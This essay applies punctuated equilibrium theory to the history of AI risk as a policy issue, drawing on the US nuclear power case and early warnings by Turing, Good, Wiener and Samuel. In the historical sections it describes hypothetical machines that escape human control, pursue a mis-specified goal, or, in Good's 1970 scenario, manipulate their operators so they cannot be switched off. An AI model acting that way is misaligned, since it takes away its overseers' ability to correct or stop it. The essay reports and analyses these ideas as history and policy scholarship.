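# Punctuated equilibrium, policy images and venue shifts in the history of AI risk

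## How policies stay fixed and then change fast

According to punctuated equilibrium theory, most government policies change little from year to year, often for decades, while a few change drastically within a short period. The American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed the theory in the early 1990s. They borrowed the name from evolutionary biology, where it refers to long periods of little change in a species, broken by rapid shifts. They trace the sudden changes in policy to how people describe an issue and which institutions deal with it, two things that tend to change together.

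AI risk, the risk that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, possibly even human extinction, seems at first to fit this pattern. For decades it occupied mainly novelists, futurists, philosophers and some computer scientists, and then in 2023 governments took it up. Whether the theory explains that history depends on exactly what Baumgartner and Jones claim, and they developed their claims by studying older and better documented subjects.

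### The puzzle

*The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones's (1991) book proposal, opens with a set of reversals. In 1955, Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, they were just as sure that nuclear power was dangerous. In 1957, the Department of Agriculture thought it could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed almost the entire South from the air. Two decades after that, the public connected pesticides with cancer and toxic waste. Both industries lost despite their wealth and allies in government.

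Political scientists at the time had good explanations for why such industries win. One school held that every group that gains influence provokes a rival group to organise, so policy settles into a balance. Another described "iron triangles", closed alliances of a government agency, a congressional committee and an industry that control policy in their area without interference. Neither readily explains a collapse. The book that came out of the proposal was first published in 1993. Its second edition, *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Jones and Baumgartner, 2010), argues that the American system both shelters privileged interests and overturns them, though not at the same time and in the same place.

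The same institutions can keep a policy fixed for years and then let it change quickly. The American nuclear industry, for example, prospered and then declined under the same constitution. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, attribute part of this pattern to the constitution itself. Separate branches, federalism and overlapping jurisdictions give opponents of change many places to block it. But once a campaign for change is under way, those overlaps also let many other officials join in, and the newcomers usually want something different from what the established officials have been doing.

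### Images, venues and monopolies

A policy image is the way people commonly understand and discuss an issue, and it combines factual claims with emotional tone. Most issues can have several images, each of which may be accurate but incomplete. Smoking, for example, is a health problem, a source of jobs and a matter of civil liberty. Cairney (2011), in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory, notes that governments restrict tobacco when they focus on health and support the industry when they focus on the economy.

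A venue is an institution with authority to make binding decisions on an issue, such as a government department, a congressional committee or a court. Few issues naturally belong to one venue, and responsibility for them moves over the years. Groups that expect to lose in one venue therefore have a reason to try another. Political scientists call this venue shopping, and groups often do it by trial and error.

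Policy subsystems handle most issues most of the time. A subsystem is made up of the specialists, officials and interested parties who deal with an issue when few others are paying attention. Some subsystems contain open rivals, but when a single interest dominates, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly. A monopoly rests on an institutional structure that limits who can take part and on a supporting idea that nobody in politics wants to oppose, such as progress or economic growth. Earlier writers on iron triangles had described the structure well enough but, in Jones and Baumgartner's view, had neglected the idea. The idea does much to keep outsiders away, because people who think well of a policy, or find it dull, do not ask for a say in it. Insiders encourage this by arguing that the questions are too technical for outsiders or that the decisions have few social effects, as bankers,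 doctors and generals have all done.

Complete policy monopolies are rare, however. A study of river projects in 1949 found the Army Corps of Engineers, the relevant committees, local politicians and the main interest groups all working toward the same goals. A study of civil aviation in the late 1950s found a much less orderly arrangement, even though the participants broadly agreed on what government should do.

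Negative feedback keeps policies stable by damping pressure for change. The standard comparison is a thermostat, which turns up the heat as the room gets colder. In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones give the example of a regulator who must keep both business and consumers content. If the regulator's decisions favour one side too much, the other organises, and the regulator shifts back towards it. Positive feedback sets policies moving, because one change makes the next more likely. For example, a politician notices that voters worry about the price of medicines and talks about it, which makes more voters worry and leads more politicians to take up the subject. Both kinds of feedback are common in politics, but Baumgartner and Jones think they do not operate on the same issue at the same time.

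### From quiet to upheaval

The mechanism begins with a shortage of attention. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, argued that people are only boundedly rational, meaning that they cannot weigh everything that bears on a choice and consciously attend to one thing at a time. Organisations can handle somewhat more because they divide the work. A government assigns thousands of issues to thousands of subsystems, which process them in parallel, but Congress and the president can deal with only one or a few prominent issues at once. Baumgartner and Jones call politics at this level macropolitics, a term they took from the political scientist Emmette Redford.

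Policy within a subsystem still changes through bargaining and small adjustments. It rarely reverses, because the participants share an outlook and the people who would want a reversal are focused on other issues.

Trouble for a monopoly usually starts with its image. Challengers draw attention to other facts. They do not need to convert the insiders, and may not even dispute the insiders' facts. Jones (1994), as summarised by Baumgartner and colleagues, argued that this is how a government can reverse a decision although nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose a policy promotes economic growth but damages human rights. Officials care about both throughout, but they think mostly about growth until a scandal draws their attention to the damage, and then they choose differently. If they had been weighing both steadily and rationally, a scandal that added little information should have changed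 their decision only a little.

When a policy's image changes, new people get involved. Someone with no view on the engineering of a product may have a firm view on whether it causes cancer. The theory owes most here to E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 about the expansion of conflict. The outcome of a political fight depends on who joins it, so the side that is losing in private has good reason to make the fight public. Insiders' technical expertise and personal contacts count for less in an emotional public campaign. Jones and Baumgartner do not treat this as a law. Established interests fight back, often with more money, and they often win. Some challengers are themselves powerful industries from another part of the economy.

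Baumgartner and Jones extended Schattschneider's argument by pointing out that a losing side can widen the fight within government, without rousing the general public. In the 1960s, environmental groups dissatisfied with a federal regulator's decisions appealed to members of Congress who had not dealt with the subject before. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in 1969. According to Cairney, the act gave such groups better access to the courts and prepared the way for the Environmental Protection Agency. A new venue also changes the discussion, because its members bring their own concerns, which can alter the policy's image again and draw in still more people.

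If this goes far enough, the issue reaches macropolitics, as crime did in the United States in the late 1960s. Press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the country's most important problem and the number of congressional hearings on it all began to move together, at a time of rising crime and major urban disorder. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together, and the issue returned to its specialists. Baumgartner and colleagues say they cannot tell which of the three was the initial cause, and they describe the process as a positive feedback in which all three are entangled. The example therefore illustrates the mechanism more than it tests it.

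An issue must reach the top of the agenda before policy on it can change much, but getting there does not guarantee a change, because opponents can still weaken a reform at the decision stage. A burst of attention can therefore occur without a burst of binding decisions.

In 1972, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem while the public ignores it, until something alarms the public and people enthusiastically expect a quick solution. When they discover what the solution would cost, their interest declines and another problem takes its place. Downs saw only a weak link between this cycle and lasting policy, because the public seldom stays interested long enough to see a matter through. But he acknowledged that institutions created during the enthusiastic phase could keep working afterwards, and Baumgartner and Jones made that observation central to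 their account. The agencies, rules and rights of access created during a few years of enthusiasm continue to shape policy through the decades of indifference that follow. The new arrangement may in time become a new monopoly.

Public excitement can therefore build a policy monopoly as well as destroy one. In a wave of enthusiasm, governments set up institutions to promote a promising activity, often with little opposition, and leave the details to experts. In a wave of criticism, outsiders attack the experts' arrangement and draw public attention to it. Cairney calls the first a Downsian mobilisation and the second a Schattschneider mobilisation, and American nuclear power went through both.

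### Nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones used long-running records to follow issues over half a century or more. For press attention, they coded entries in the *Readers' Guide*, an index of American periodicals, and in the *New York Times*. For Congress, they used the listings of the Congressional Information Service. They also used a directory of associations, stock indices, regulatory data and "reality checks", their term for figures on the social or economic problem a policy was meant to fix. The proposal lists eight issues, including pesticides, smoking, car safety and child abuse, but Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson later gave the total as nine in *Studying Policy Dynamics*.

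The number of articles indicates how much attention an issue receives, and the balance of favourable and unfavourable ones indicates which image prevails. Hearings show whether Congress is interested, and sorting them by committee shows which part of Congress has taken the issue up. The reality checks test whether people pay more attention to a problem because it has got worse. Baumgartner and Jones concluded that issues commonly rise and fall on the public agenda without any important change in the issues themselves. These measures are crude, since the tone of magazine articles, for example, is direct evidence of what editors printed but only indirect evidence of what readers or officials believed.

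Civilian nuclear power began with enthusiasm, much of it inspired by the government. Reactors represented a peaceful use of the technology used in a terrible weapon, and they promised lower bills, jobs, cleaner air and less dependence on imported oil. Behind this image, a small group of institutions took charge. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that licensed reactors, was primarily responsible for protecting the public from the hazards of civilian nuclear energy until 1975, according to an official history reprinted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1997). But a companion volume from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission records that the agency devoted most of its attention and resources to nuclear weapons and to promoting commercial nuclear power.

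Congress had concentrated its own oversight in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. The committee was strong, and its reputation was still good in 2004, when the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed it as the model for a new committee on intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. The commission was drawn to the idea of a single committee in charge of the whole subject, but that same arrangement had made the Joint Committee half of a policy monopoly.

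As the work moved from deciding on a nuclear programme to building one, the press, the public and most politicians lost interest, leaving the agency, its committee and the industry's experts to run the programme.

Opposition grew from the late 1960s among environmentalists, local residents and some nuclear scientists. They could first challenge the monopoly through one of its own procedures, the public hearings that the agency held before it licensed a reactor. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* relates that citizen groups feared a plant might blow up and scatter lethal radioactivity, but had not been able to find a respectable technical basis for that fear. They had to argue about more mundane matters, such as a possible increase in cancer. The rules of the venue thus limited which image of nuclear power its critics could present, so the support of scientists mattered. When the Union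 of Concerned Scientists contested the licence of the Pilgrim reactor, one of dozens then under construction, the agency faced opponents who could argue in its own technical language. Cairney adds that campaigns of this kind work best where the experts are already visibly divided and the press has already turned critical.

By the 1970s coverage had increased, and unfavourable articles began to outnumber favourable ones. Nuclear power also came before more venues in those years. More congressional committees took it up, and they were increasingly hostile. Congress had not written the environmental act of 1969 specifically for reactors, but the act became a tool against them when the courts applied it to licences that the Atomic Energy Commission had already granted. State and local governments used planning law to delay construction. Neither the commission nor the Joint Committee could now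 decide a reactor's fate alone. In 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation of reactors without the task of promoting them, and Congress later abolished the Joint Committee.

Nuclear power already had an image of danger before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania in 1979. By then the press had been unfavourable for years, the old regulator was gone and, by Cairney's 2011 count, nobody had commissioned a new plant in the United States for two years. The accident fixed that image in the public mind, but the order of events counts against the popular account that it alone turned the country against nuclear power.

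The change in nuclear power's image did not undo the earlier expansion. The public took about twenty years to recognise the costs of the nuclear programme, and by then it was too far advanced to reverse easily. The United States stopped expanding nuclear power and regulated it more strictly, but the existing plants stayed. In the 2009 edition of their book, Baumgartner and Jones allowed that concern about climate change might make nuclear power's image favourable again.

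It is hard to tell how much of this the image caused. Investors also lost confidence in the industry, and their reasons are hard to separate from the politics because delays, lawsuits and stricter rules all make a reactor more expensive. The case shows that image, venues and policy changed in the same period and in a plausible order, but it is weaker evidence about why the image began to change. Robinson (2016), in *Cultural Change and Policy Images in Policy Subsystems*, returned to the Atomic Energy Commission to study that question, arguing that scholars still knew relatively little about what makes an image turn negative so quickly. Drawing on a theory that people's cultural commitments shape which risks they perceive, he argues that the commission's imagery had suited an earlier culture and that the culture then changed. If he is right, part of the explanation is a slower change in the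 audience's culture, separate from the interaction between images and venues.

### What the theory cannot foresee

Baumgartner and Jones make predictions about a whole political system, such as how yearly budget changes should be distributed, but not about particular upheavals. Researchers have tested such system-wide predictions statistically. For a single issue, Baumgartner and colleagues concede, "we cannot foresee the timing or the outcomes of the punctuations". The reason is positive feedback, which they compare to grains of sand falling one at a time on a pile. Most grains do nothing, some start a small slide, and occasionally one that looks like the others brings down a whole side. Similarly, a major policy change may follow a huge event or a long series of minor ones.

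They also acknowledge a more awkward consequence, which is that a scholar can "predict" how an issue will go by studying only quiet periods, or by waiting until it is known which campaigns succeeded. Anyone who explains a past change by a new image and a new venue is doing the latter. Issues that acquired a new image but led to no policy change leave fewer records and attract fewer historians, so a collection of successes will make the mechanism look more reliable than it is.

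The other limit is that spreading a conflict does not always help the weaker side. Schattschneider had suggested that it does, and nuclear power fits that pattern, but Baumgartner and colleagues report a counterexample from Virginie Guiraudon's research on immigration policy in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. Taking immigrants' rights into electoral politics did not necessarily help immigrants, since a group that loses among specialists may lose by more among voters. Organisations defending those rights did better in national courts, which are narrow and rather secluded venues. Their opponents then went venue shopping too, and used the European Union to weaken those victories.

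## What counts as an image or a venue for AI risk

Baumgartner and Jones based their theory on studies of government, and the venues in their nuclear power case were agencies, committees, courts and local authorities. Much of the history of AI risk happened in university institutes, at academic conferences and inside companies. None of these can pass a law, so anyone who calls them venues has to explain what the word means when applied to them. The term "image" also needs some adjustment, because people can hold one view of AI and another of its risks.

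### Images of AI and images of its risk

An image of AI risk includes a view on whether the danger exists, what kind of problem it is and whose job it is to solve it. Someone who thinks of AI as a source of economic growth may at first regard the fear that it could escape control as science fiction, and later accept that the danger is real but expect engineers at AI companies to deal with it. That person's image of AI risk has changed, even though their opinion of AI is as favorable as before.

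Facts alone do not settle what kind of problem something is. In *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, Perry and Uuk (2019) borrow the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis's example that better information can show how AIDS spreads, but not whether it is a health, educational, political or moral issue. They also describe how campaigners against autonomous weapons, which are a separate harm from AI risk, first warned of "armed quadcopters" and got little press coverage. They then called the weapons "slaughterbots" and released a short film, which the press covered widely. It is hard to say how much of the coverage was due to the name and how much to the film.

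In a chapter they planned to call "Politics without Opponents", Baumgartner and Jones classed drug abuse and child abuse as issues with only one respectable side, since nobody in politics can defend either. AI risk does not belong in this category, even though almost nobody defends human extinction. People can dispute the risk without defending the harm by saying that it will not happen.

Following an image over time requires some way of measuring it. *Setting the AI Agenda (2024)* sorted opinion pieces in leading Swedish newspapers, from before and after the release of ChatGPT, by whether they emphasised short-term risk, long-term risk or neither. It defined short-term risks as concrete ones that the use of AI might soon bring, and long-term risks as "hypothetical or existential". These categories record which risks a piece emphasised but not its attitude to them, so a piece mocking the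 fear of extinction would be counted with one sharing it. Putting "hypothetical" and "existential" together also suggests that existential risks are hypothetical, which many people worried about AI risk would reject.

### Who can decide what

One rough way to compare the venues where people took up AI risk is to ask what each can decide and who has to comply.

| Institution | What it can decide | Whom its decisions bind |
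|---|---|---|
| Philosophy department | Appointments, teaching and, with its university, degrees | Its staff and students |
| Machine-learning conference | Which papers to accept, and the rules for submitting them | Authors who submit papers |
| AI company | Which models to train, whether to release them and on what terms | Its employees, and customers who accept its terms |
| Government | What the law requires, allows and forbids | Everyone in its jurisdiction, including the other three |

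A philosophy department can hire someone who writes about AI risk, but that doesn't settle any question about AI risk itself. Conference organisers can reject a paper, but its authors can send it elsewhere or put it online. Departments and conference organisers have some power over careers, and so over what researchers choose to work on, but none over what a company builds.

Companies are the hardest case because their decisions can have large effects even though they lack a government's authority. When a company releases a model, people who never agreed to the decision have to live with the results, and if the model is dangerous, those results could be worse than those of most laws. But if the company withholds the model, a rival can release a similar one the next day. A government can forbid both companies to release such models and punish them if they disobey.

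In the strict sense, only governments are venues for AI risk. Companies can reasonably be called venues by extension, because they make direct decisions about the dangerous technology. Conferences are venues in a weaker sense, for decisions about research. A philosophy department is barely a venue, and is more accurately a place where people develop an image of AI risk. Governments can lend some of their authority to private bodies, for example by legally requiring companies to follow an industry standard, but the government still makes the binding decision.

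### Does the wider sense empty the word?

If all these places count as venues, "AI risk moved to a new venue" may mean only that different people began to discuss it. Every issue that gains attention gains it somewhere, so no case could prove the theory wrong. Political scientists also have simpler terms for a growing audience. In *Punctuated Equilibrium*, Cairney describes the four audiences that Roger Cobb and Charles Elder distinguished in 1972, each contained within the next: people who already sympathise, groups that mobilise on particular issues, educated people with a general interest in politics, and the general public. Much of the history of AI risk could be told as a spread from the smallest of these audiences to the larger ones. Baumgartner and Jones themselves treat appealing to the public and seeking another venue as different strategies.

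One reply is that policy scholars have already used "venue" more broadly. Timmermans and Scholten (2006) studied immigrant policy and assisted reproduction in the Netherlands in *The political flow of wisdom*. They argue that science, together with the arrangements for producing and spreading it, can be a venue that either takes the politics out of an issue or feeds a dispute about it. They connect dealings between experts and policymakers to how policy monopolies are maintained and attacked. This is good support for counting a research institute as a venue once officials depend on its advice. It is weaker support for counting one that officials have never heard of, because the Dutch experts were dealing with policymakers.

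Baumgartner and colleagues point out that Herbert Simon developed the idea of bounded rationality to explain organisations in business as well as in government. Company leaders, like legislators, delegate most matters and attend to a few, so a new description of a problem might change what they do much as it changes what a legislature does. This similarity justifies using the theory's account of attention inside a company, but it does not give the company authority over anyone else.

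The wider sense of "venue" seems worth keeping when we can name a decision, the people who could not ignore it, and another institution that might have decided differently. Otherwise, "audience" is the better word.

A move between institutions is not necessarily venue shopping. *Venue Shopping, Political Strategy, and Policy Change*, an article on Canadian forest campaigns, describes the practice as finding a "decision setting" with good prospects, but adds that groups also choose venues to suit their own needs and identities. A researcher who moves from a philosophy institute to a machine-learning conference may want a more favourable decision, or just colleagues and a job.

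### Monopoly or absence

In the nuclear case, policy changed when a monopoly broke down. A similar monopoly on AI risk is hard to find, because for most of this history no agency was in charge of the subject and insiders had no policy on it to protect.

In 2019, Perry and Uuk thought that people had little incentive to organise around AI risk because it seemed remote, costly, abstract and uncertain. They added that parts of the field were too young to have established coalitions. They cited a survey in which 82% of Americans said that AI and robots should be managed carefully, but people can hold that opinion without taking an active part in the issue. This resembles the "pre-problem" stage, the first in Downs's cycle. Cairney adds that an issue may stay off the agenda because the state has never dealt with it, or because it looks too expensive or impossible to solve.

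The better place to look for a monopoly may be AI development rather than AI risk. The Atomic Energy Commission and its allies had a monopoly on nuclear power, so the equivalent would be a group that had a monopoly on AI development and kept talk of catastrophe out. There is some evidence of an idea that could have supported such a monopoly. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) summarises a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. In all four countries, officials presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, usually as part of a long history of technological progress. The institutions are much harder to identify, because AI had many funders and many uses, and no body licensed it as the commission licensed reactors.

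Powerful interests can also keep a subject off the agenda without a formal monopoly, by using accepted values and institutions to limit what people debate. Political scientists call this non-decision-making. Perry and Uuk cite Seth Baum's warning about "politicized skepticism", meaning doubts people raise to shut down a concern that threatens their interests, and they suspect some large AI companies and academics of it. They compare its possible effect to the tobacco industry's influence on smoking research. But they are inferring the motive, and someone who works for an AI company may sincerely think the danger is far-fetched. Arguing against an idea in public also does not exclude anyone from the debate.

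An absence of congressional hearings would fit either account, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere:

- Attempts to raise the issue. If people asked an official or a funder to take up AI risk and were refused, the reasons for the refusal matter. If hardly anyone asked, absence is the likelier explanation.
- Private records. Minutes, grant reviews and letters might show insiders discussing how to keep the subject out, or show that it never crossed their minds.
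- Shared discussion. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2023), in *Agenda-setting in nascent policy subsystems*, distinguish young subsystems from established ones partly by whether people in different venues discuss the same issues and policy instruments or talk past one another. A monopoly needs a subsystem to dominate.
- What happens at the end. When a monopoly breaks down, somebody loses power, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. When an absence ends, governments can set up new offices without taking anything away from an old one.

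On the evidence so far, AI risk is better described as absent from government attention than as subject to a policy monopoly, though a monopoly on AI development is possible but unproven. Cairney traces equilibrium either to dominance within government or to political forces that cancel each other out, so absence alone is not an equilibrium. If governments had simply never considered AI risk, they could still turn to it suddenly, but no equilibrium would have broken down.

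A monopoly could also form later, with specialists in AI risk as its insiders. Most of what it would need is a gatekeeper and an accepted reason for leaving matters to experts. Perry and Uuk suggest that these specialists might gain access to government by working on nearer-term problems, then act as gatekeepers who block policies that would increase the danger. *The Stories We Govern By* criticises the advocates of existential-risk narratives for preferring government by experts to wider democratic debate.

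### Earlier uses of policy theory

Perry and Uuk's essay is the closest thing to a predecessor, although they wrote it to advise reformers. They follow a policy through five stages, from identifying a problem to evaluating the results, and use two theories. In the multiple streams framework, an issue gets onto the agenda when an advocate joins a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics during a brief opening. The Go program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol led to much discussion of AI, especially in China, and they think it could help create such an opening. The advocacy coalition framework explains policy by the beliefs that hold each rival alliance together, the deepest of which hardly ever change.

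Perry and Uuk's essay includes punctuated equilibrium theory only in a list of theories they did not discuss. The theory differs from the coalition approach mainly in attributing change to shifts of attention rather than systems of belief. Perry and Uuk also acknowledge a standard criticism of their five stages, that dividing a process into steps does not explain what moves the process from one step to the next.

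Others have applied similar theories to AI policy in general. *Looking through a policy window* uses the multiple streams framework to analyse 63 strategic documents on AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to find out how a new issue becomes partisan. No published work appears to apply punctuated equilibrium theory in full to the history of AI risk.

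### Periods, and four questions to put to them

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) divides the history of AI risk into three eras. In the first, until about 2000, writers such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good speculated about advanced AI. In the second, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, analysed advanced AI as a rational agent pursuing a goal. That era ended with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the third, researchers had more money, ran more experiments and worked increasingly on neural networks of the kind that companies were building.

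These boundaries follow changes in how researchers worked. The chapter was written by people who want the field to mature further, and it presents the field's history as a process of maturing, with little about who had the power to make decisions. It also ends before governments became involved in 2023, so none of the institutions it covers is a venue in the strict sense. Testing Baumgartner and Jones's theory requires asking four further questions about each period.

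1. What was the dominant image of AI risk, and among whom?
2. Who could decide something about it, and whom would the decision bind?
3. What brought in new participants? A new image is one possible answer, but so are better AI, more money and organised campaigning.
4. What institution remained when attention fell?

Burden et al. answer much of this question for 2000 to 2014. Within a small circle, the dominant image was of a machine that does harm because it pursues the wrong goal too well. Online communities brought people in, and the new institutes and a shared vocabulary remained. The institutes could hire researchers but could not bind any developer. By 2014, the image had changed and new organisations had formed, but nobody had made a binding decision about AI risk.

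The start of their third era is harder to interpret. They attribute the new talent and funding to both the attention *Superintelligence* received and the success of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), which took off from 2012. A new image and a more capable technology arrived at almost the same time, so the dates alone cannot show which brought people in.

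## Fiction, futurism and early scientific warnings, 1863–2000

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world" and recommended destroying all of them. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, robots kill every human being except one. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, collected these and later ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe in a timeline that runs to 1993. He concluded that the ideas had developed gradually as they passed from person to person, rather than coming from a few great minds.

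By 1970 writers had published much of what later became the image of AI risk, including machines that follow orders too literally and machines that stop people from switching them off. Yet no government or major funder appears to have acted on the danger before 2000.

### Turing and Good

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, described in a 1951 lecture how computers might learn and improve. He thought that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. He did not say why machines in control would treat people badly.

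In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Burden et al. quote him as saying that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The argument gives a reason to expect machines to improve on themselves, but not at any particular speed, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

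In 1970 Good also proposed an association to consider ultraintelligent machines, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He already doubted that operators could simply cut the power, since the machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. *History of AI Risk Thought* (pedrochaves et al.) points out that the discussion Good hoped for did not happen by 1980. Neither it nor Muehlhauser mentions anyone who opposed the association, so people seem to have ignored the proposal rather than rejected it. That fits a lack of interest better than a monopoly keeping the subject out, although histories of ideas are unlikely to record a refusal.

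### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, and wanted the public to hear about its dangers. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his decision to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity". In 1949 he drafted an essay for the *New York Times* warning that machines would do what people ask, not what they ought to ask. His argument did not require machines to be cleverer than people. The newspaper did not run the essay at the time, according to Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*.

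On 27 December 1959, Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* published a version of it the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People inferred from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

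His counterexample was a checkers program developed at IBM. A simple checkers program scores each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, then plays the highest-scoring one. A learning program also reviews its past games from time to time and changes the weights to those that best match the games it won. The IBM program learned this way, and after 10 to 20 hours of play and training it could beat its programmer.

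Wiener concluded that programmers lose track of how a learning machine reaches its decisions. He allowed that they might always be able to work it out eventually, but the machine could have finished its task long before they did. An off switch is little use to an operator who does not know when to press it, and Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot feel the position of his limbs.

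The delay is dangerous because a machine pursues the goal that people gave it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles that nobody wants. Wiener's worst case was a learning machine in charge of nuclear missiles. It would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. He wrote that when people cannot interfere with a machine after starting it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

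Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* later that year. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage that Pessimists Archive quotes. He added that a machine has no will and restated the belief Wiener had rejected, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put into it.

Burck (1964) reported Samuel's reasons at more length in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature for *Fortune*. Samuel accepted that machines would learn from experience, modify their own rules and even design more powerful machines, but only after someone had shown them how. He thought that showing them would take more understanding than the machine itself had, so people's control over machines would grow as people understood more. He said his program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it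 complete in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years.

That last point supports Wiener more than Samuel. If the analysis would take a person years, nobody can check it before the machine acts. Samuel was right that a program's output follows from its instructions and data, but that does not mean the programmer can foresee it, and Samuel evidently had not foreseen the moves that beat him. Wiener's argument does not require the machine to have a will either, since his bottle factory does damage by following its owner's instructions exactly.

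Samuel's reply works better against another part of Wiener's article, which compared machines to slaves and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together, because a clever slave may come to dominate his master. But a slave does this because he has wishes of his own. Wiener gave no good reason to think a machine would have any, and Samuel could fairly ask where they would come from.

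Some of Wiener's examples are also weak. The owner of the bottle factory had six months to look in the warehouse and stop production, so the problem was his inattention, not a machine too fast to correct. The missile example does combine a badly chosen goal with great speed, but it depends on a government handing the decision to a machine, which Wiener said only was quite likely. His evidence about learning came from a board game, and he admitted that the program was still clumsy at finishing games it was winning.

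Samuel acknowledged that a machine as complex as the brain was a possible exception to his argument and might act independently of people, but he thought the chance of building one was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported him with an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. But the average figures in Burck's article, 10 billion cells with 100 connections each, give a total of about $10.5 billion at those prices.

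In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, Samuel looks like a specialist defending a favourable image of his technology. IBM had an interest in it. Before Samuel demonstrated an early version of the checkers program, the company's president predicted that the demonstration would raise the share price by 15 points, and it did. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) assured an audience of social scientists that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Other specialists defended computers similarly. In remarks printed alongside *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a magazine interview with Wiener, the computer scientist Robert Fano compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands.

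Commercial interest probably does not fully explain Samuel's view, because he still held it 15 years after retiring from IBM (Samuel 1981). Asked to comment on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s, he complained of Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called the fears largely unjustified. He found the older paper much closer to his own view, since Wiener had written there that the dangers of machines were those of human stupidity, not of an independent will.

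The exchange also lacked a pending decision from which outsiders could be excluded, which a defence of a monopoly requires. *Science* published both men's articles, and newspapers presented Wiener as a better-informed Butler. Muehlhauser's timeline of the subject includes neither article. When a reader objected that it left out the sceptics, he asked who had criticised such ideas before 1993. Samuel had criticised at least the general fear of uncontrollable machines. Wiener's article has lasted better, and *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks AI poses to society, cites it as an early warning about giving machines the wrong purpose.

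### What people argued about instead

Funders had the most power over AI research, and in the United States many of them were military. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) reports that the Office of Naval Research paid for the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network, because the Navy hoped that a computer that could learn would help it manage increasingly complex operations. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored symposiums on self-organising systems, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency supported AI research at MIT. These bodies could start or end a line of research, so they were the closest thing AI had to a venue.

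The researchers they funded disagreed fiercely about how much machines could do. According to Burck, the most controversial question was whether a machine could ever form concepts and generalise as people do. Herbert Simon, whose work on attention Baumgartner and Jones later used, was also an AI pioneer and one of the optimists. In 1957 he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and he still stood by that prediction in 1964. Philosophers were more interested in consciousness. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes a contributor to a 1960 volume who thought a machine made of protein might be conscious, but not one made of vacuum tubes. Wiener wrote for the same volume.

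The general public worried more about jobs. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong. Thirty-four prominent intellectuals signed *The Triple Revolution*, a statement largely about automation and unemployment, and more than 500 newspapers and magazines covered it within a year, according to Modern Age's *To get the whole world out of bed*. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) describes a debate over whether weak demand or automation caused unemployment.

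Unions took up this issue with specific demands. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, campaigned for a 30-hour week at 40 hours' pay. Walter Reuther, the leader of the car workers' union, bargained for a guaranteed annual wage, which would give employers less reason to replace people with machines. Wiener, by contrast, ended his article by asking readers to imagine where the new techniques might lead, a request that no employer or legislator could grant.

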